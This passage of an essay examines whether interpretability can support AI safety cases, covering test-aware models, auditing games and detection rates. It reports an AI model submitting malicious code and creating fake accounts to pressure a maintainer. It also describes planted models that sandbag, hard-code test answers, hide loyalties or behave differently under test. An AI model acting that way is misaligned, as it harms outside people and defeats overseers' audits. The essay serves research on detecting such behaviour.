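Instrumentalists hold that if an explanation predicts a network's behavior, it doesn't matter whether the network really works that way. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes their view that scientific models, such as the ideal gas, are useful fictions that are "true enough" to predict and act on. Realists want an explanation to describe parts and steps that exist in the network. *Evaluating Explanations* makes this a condition for calling an explanation mechanistic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations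 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends the condition with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes were not real.

A false explanation of a network can still match its correct answers, because any correct method for the task gives the same answers. Predicting the network's surprising mistakes is better evidence that an explanation describes its real mechanism, since few false explanations would predict the same mistakes.

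*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favors a pragmatic view but points out that realists also need evidence that singles out one explanation. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who judge explanations only by their usefulness need similar evidence. Success on a test task supports a conclusion about other tasks only if researchers can rule out explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail elsewhere.

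An explanation can be wrong in many details and still predict well on a new input, as long as those details remain unimportant there. The ideal gas model, for example, ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. Physicists can use it safely because they have a more accurate account of what it leaves out, so they expect it to fail when a gas is dense. Someone who uses the three-step rule for GPT-2 has no such account of the parts it omits, and whether those parts remain unimportant on a new input depends on the network's internals.

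### What separately trained networks share

A mechanism that appears in many separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run, and researchers might be able to apply what they learn about it in one network to another. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for such shared mechanisms in the form of algorithmic cores, which are small sets of directions in a network's internal values that are necessary and sufficient for a task.

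Schiffman first trained three small transformers on sequences in which the chance of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Schiffman then fitted a matrix A to describe how the values z in each core change from one symbol to the next:

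z(t+1) ≈ A z(t)

The eigenvalues of A describe how the state shrinks, grows or rotates, and they do not depend on the choice of axes. They were nearly the same in all three networks and matched those of the process that generated the data, so the networks had apparently learned the same process in different coordinates. The three networks that do modular addition were less alike. They all used rotations, but not the same ones, so someone who had studied one network could have predicted another's general method but not its details.

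Schiffman also studied six language models, from GPT-2 small to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. For name-tracking, each model had one core at the repeated name and another at the last word. Schiffman fitted a linear rule in one model to predict the second core from the first, then applied it to another model. On average, the transferred rule predicted 60% of the change in the second core when the first was swapped, compared with 77% for a rule fitted to the target model.

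This partly escapes the extrapolator's circle. Schiffman lined up the models' axes using internal values from ordinary runs, without performing any swaps in the target, and could then predict the result of an experiment by combining partial information about one model with a mechanism from another.

However, the experiment intervened on sentences of a familiar kind, even though their names and wording were new. A researcher must also specify the task first, and the method then selects the directions that a network needs to perform it well. Two networks could therefore share a core and still make different mistakes. Even if the bracket classifiers shared a core, it could not explain why they disagreed about badly nested strings. Testing Schiffman's six models on sentences that GPT-2 gets wrong would show whether models with similar cores also make similar errors.

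## What this means for safety arguments based on interpretability

To show that a model is safe to release, its developers have to predict how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested. They can set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relied on interpretability might have these steps:

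1. Researchers have found all of the model's mechanisms that are relevant to harmful behavior.
2. None of these mechanisms would produce harmful behavior on any input the model might receive.
3. The model has no source of behavior other than its mechanisms.
4. Therefore, the model will not behave harmfully, even in situations nobody has tested.

Step 3 holds for any network. Step 2 requires descriptions that stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and the descriptions of GPT-2's name-tracking circuit and the bracket classifiers often did not stay accurate. Step 1 also requires that researchers have missed nothing.

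### Checking every feature

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the hope behind this argument, which is to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". This claim concerns the worst case on any data, whereas machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on a known kind of data. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to check the claim if they had a complete set of the model's features, the separate properties or concepts that its internal values represent. Going through the features one by one would, in some sense, cover everything the model might do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failing.

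One obstacle is superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so people can't list the features by listing the neurons. There may also be too many features for people to check. Olah hopes the features form families that people can understand together, much as a large database is manageable if its entries share a structure. Other AI systems could do the checking, but people would then have to trust those systems, and ways around that problem might make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

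Even with a complete list of features, researchers would have to work out what the model does with them on every input that matters. Finding a feature for lies, for example, does not show that the model lies to its users, because a model needs some way to represent lying just to recognize a lie in a novel. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions the premise of the plan to check every feature, which it traces to Olah's note and an earlier paper. The plan makes sense only if a strong version of the idea that networks consist of features is true, and the essay argues that it probably isn't. A list of features would omit any computation that took another form.

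Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for a similar result on a narrower problem: jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into revealing information it should withhold. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei suggests that looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. Saying that all jailbreaks are blocked is also a claim of absence, because it means no working jailbreak remains.

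### Why one correct prediction is not enough

Let f(x) be a model's output on input x, and let H be the set of harmful outputs. A successful prediction from a mechanism has the form

f(x) = y, for a chosen input x

whereas the safety argument has to establish that

f(x) is not in H, for every input x the model might receive

A correct prediction is good evidence that a mechanism exists, but even many correct predictions can't rule out other mechanisms. Goh and colleagues had reason to expect, from just one of CLIP's neurons, that dollar signs would make the model classify an image as a piggy bank. To claim that no writing could fool CLIP, they would have had to account for the whole network.

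Mechanisms that stay inactive while researchers study a model, like the units that Liu and Chen planted, are especially easy to miss. Compact proofs cover every input, but so far only for very small networks on tasks with exact right answers.

### Models that recognize a test

The main reason to look inside despite these difficulties is that a model's behavior in tests may be a poor sample of its behavior in use. Suppose that a model can detect signs of a test and responds differently when it finds them:

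f(x) = g(x) if x looks like a test, and h(x) otherwise

Testers will see only g, while users will get h, and statistical forecasts of rare failures can't bridge this gap.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that recent models could tell the tests of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, from real deployment data when prompted to do so. This doesn't show that models make the distinction unprompted or change their behavior because of it, but it makes good test results harder to interpret. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that in its tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed the models' behavior, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

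Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for awareness that a model does not express in writing. Karvonen and colleagues cite its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nobody knows whether the models had such awareness in these cases, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the tools. Anthropic hedges most of its examples for this reason.

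A July 2026 incident showed another way a model's apparent beliefs about testing can matter. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 acted against real people unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

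In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

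In this incident, a model behaved badly towards real people while its reasoning treated them as part of a test. The more usual worry is that a model will behave well because it has detected a test. In both cases, behavior alone doesn't reveal how the test conditions matter. The reasoning about simulation may not have caused the attacks, since the model also attacked in cases where its own answers implied the victims were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

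UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Better training would be a reassuring explanation, because the improvement should then carry over to real use, but it might not if the newer models had only become better at noticing tests. The same test results fit both explanations, so evidence from inside the models could be very valuable if the tools can supply it. Karvonen and colleagues consider their negative result on ordinary prompt edits a bad sign for these harder cases.

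### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards (*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, 2025). Supporters of that view reason that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want to hear, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda agrees that outputs are unreliable evidence, but thinks interpretability also fails to meet the standard these supporters apply to behavioral tests. Superposition and the errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions even about a model that isn't deceptive. Nanda also thinks it implausible in general that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

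Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioral testing to reach this for AI far more capable than people without a breakthrough. Nanda's main reservation is that large numbers of AI researchers might produce one, and Nanda does not feel able to predict what they would achieve.

Nanda proposes combining several imperfect methods instead. If two methods each miss 40% of deceptive models and their misses are independent, together they miss only 16%, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first. Interpretability could be worth including because it may fail in different cases from behavioral tests. In those tests, developers could edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it is not being tested, or question many copies that cannot coordinate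 and look for inconsistent answers.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team has since moved from trying to understand models completely to using methods that succeed on measurable tasks connected to safety. One example was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's internal values as it runs) was more effective than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works. Introducing the interview, Robert Wiblin says Nanda now sees the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

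This is a sensible way to judge practical tools, but a tool's success by this standard does not establish either of the first two steps of the safety argument. For example, a steering method may help testers by reducing signs of test awareness even if no one knows how the model recognizes a test or what else would trigger the same behavior.

### Replies to Nanda

One commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argued that evidence from inside a model is sometimes necessary. A safe model and a dangerous one might give identical results in every test, as the two bracket checkers do on familiar strings. However, this shows only that behavioral evidence is insufficient, and interpretability might be insufficient too.

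In another exchange, Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they had not missed a circuit for deception. One reply proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, so they would not have to search the rest for such a circuit. Another commenter objected that no explanation so far accounted for more than roughly 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts it covered. Another objection was that clearly labeled parts may still contain information nobody has understood, for example in the exact strength of each feature. A model rebuilt from those parts could therefore reproduce the behavior that researchers meant to exclude.

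Under a more modest proposal, developers would only need to find out whether deception is common and increasing across model generations, or rare and decreasing. That wouldn't require a list of every feature, but the measurement would have to stay accurate on each new generation. One probe reportedly detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. When asked about it, Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new models.

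Commenters also worried about the behavioral methods Nanda favors. Companies heavily train their products to sound friendly, so the products' outputs might hide more than those of the models academics usually study. One commenter therefore preferred AI control, which relies on safeguards meant to work even if nobody can detect that a model is deceptive. Nanda agreed in principle with the concern about trained outputs, but thought some behavioral methods could still work.

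### What helped auditors find hidden behavior

Researchers can test some of these claims with auditing games, in which one group hides a behavior in a model and auditors try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites one such game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to the discovery. The game also included no harmless models designed to mislead the auditors, so it did not test how often auditors raise false alarms.

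*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat each audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

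Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internal values. The three best tools were all black-box and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. They made the model being tested continue plain text, write the user's next message, or continue a reply that the tool had started.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
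| None | – | 35.5% |
| Plain text continuation, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplied opening words, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat. For models that had learned the behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either type beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

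Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but still did not reach the correct answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of such problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a better agent might use the same tools more effectively.

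Black-box methods can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to act for a particular party under a certain condition. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model favored, even when they knew the condition that activated it. A real auditor probably would not know whom the model favored. The result shows that a narrow behavior can easily escape black-box tests, but it does not show that white-box tools would have found it.

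The success of black-box auditing also seems to depend on how much a model reveals in its written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age on medical questions. The more often a model's reasoning explicitly used the bias, the more successful black-box audits were, with a correlation of 0.79. Such audits would therefore be least reliable for a model that acts on a bias without mentioning it.

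### Using internals to suggest tests

An auditor can use a model's internals to form a suspicion, then check it by observing the model's behavior. This requires much less accuracy than a safety guarantee, because a wrong suspicion only wastes time. In *AuditBench*, for example, an agent audited models that were skeptical of AI regulation. With ordinary chat, it discovered the skepticism in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because it saw features related to AI governance and asked about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

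Planted behaviors may also make white-box tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behavior often leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but appear nowhere in the prompt. Naturally occurring behaviors more often depend on something already in the prompt, so the related concepts don't stand out. This may explain why tools that succeeded in auditing games did not help on Karvonen and colleagues' test.

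The researchers also examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. In one, a model reported the correct answer to a calculation and silently ignored the wrong answer from its calculator, because it had already worked out the answer itself. The researchers described each behavior to two older Claude models without revealing the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the correct explanation was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. A description of the behavior was therefore usually enough to suggest the cause in these cases, though interpretability tools may still be useful for scanning thousands of conversations for unusual signs.

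### Using internals to flag hidden ability

A probe can also flag suspicious internal activity while a model runs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability and so appears less dangerous than it is. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits. A second team had 160 hours of work to find the sandbagging models without training any of the five.

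That team judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate the outputs of a genuinely weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. Probes for deception did better than black-box methods and correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests. But they raised false alarms, partly because one of the planted habits was using too many double negatives.

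The team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for removing sandbagging, even though it is unreliable for detection. They caution that real sandbagging might be harder to remove than underperformance tied to a password.

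The study had only two sandbagging models in the main game, too few to provide a reliable detection rate. It does support using probes as one source of warnings, especially when a model has been trained to produce innocent-looking outputs. But anyone relying on a probe has to recheck it when the inputs change, as the Llama results also suggest.

### How much a clean audit can rule out

A guarantee of absence makes the greatest demand on auditors, because they must be able to conclude something from finding nothing. Suppose that a model has a hidden harmful behavior with probability p, and that an audit would find it with probability d. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the behavior is present after a clean result is

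p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behavior, and the audit is as effective as the best tool in *AuditBench*, which succeeded 58% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 4.5%. With the 22.2% average success rate for the hardest group of models, the chance is still about 8%. To lower it to 0.1%, the audit would have to find more than 99% of hidden behaviors.

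None of these audits came close to that rate overall, with or without access to internals. The calculation also assumes that audits detect behaviors that arise naturally in training as often as they detect planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find, and they do not know which of their training methods best represents future models. If natural behaviors are harder to detect, an audit that finds nothing would justify even less confidence.
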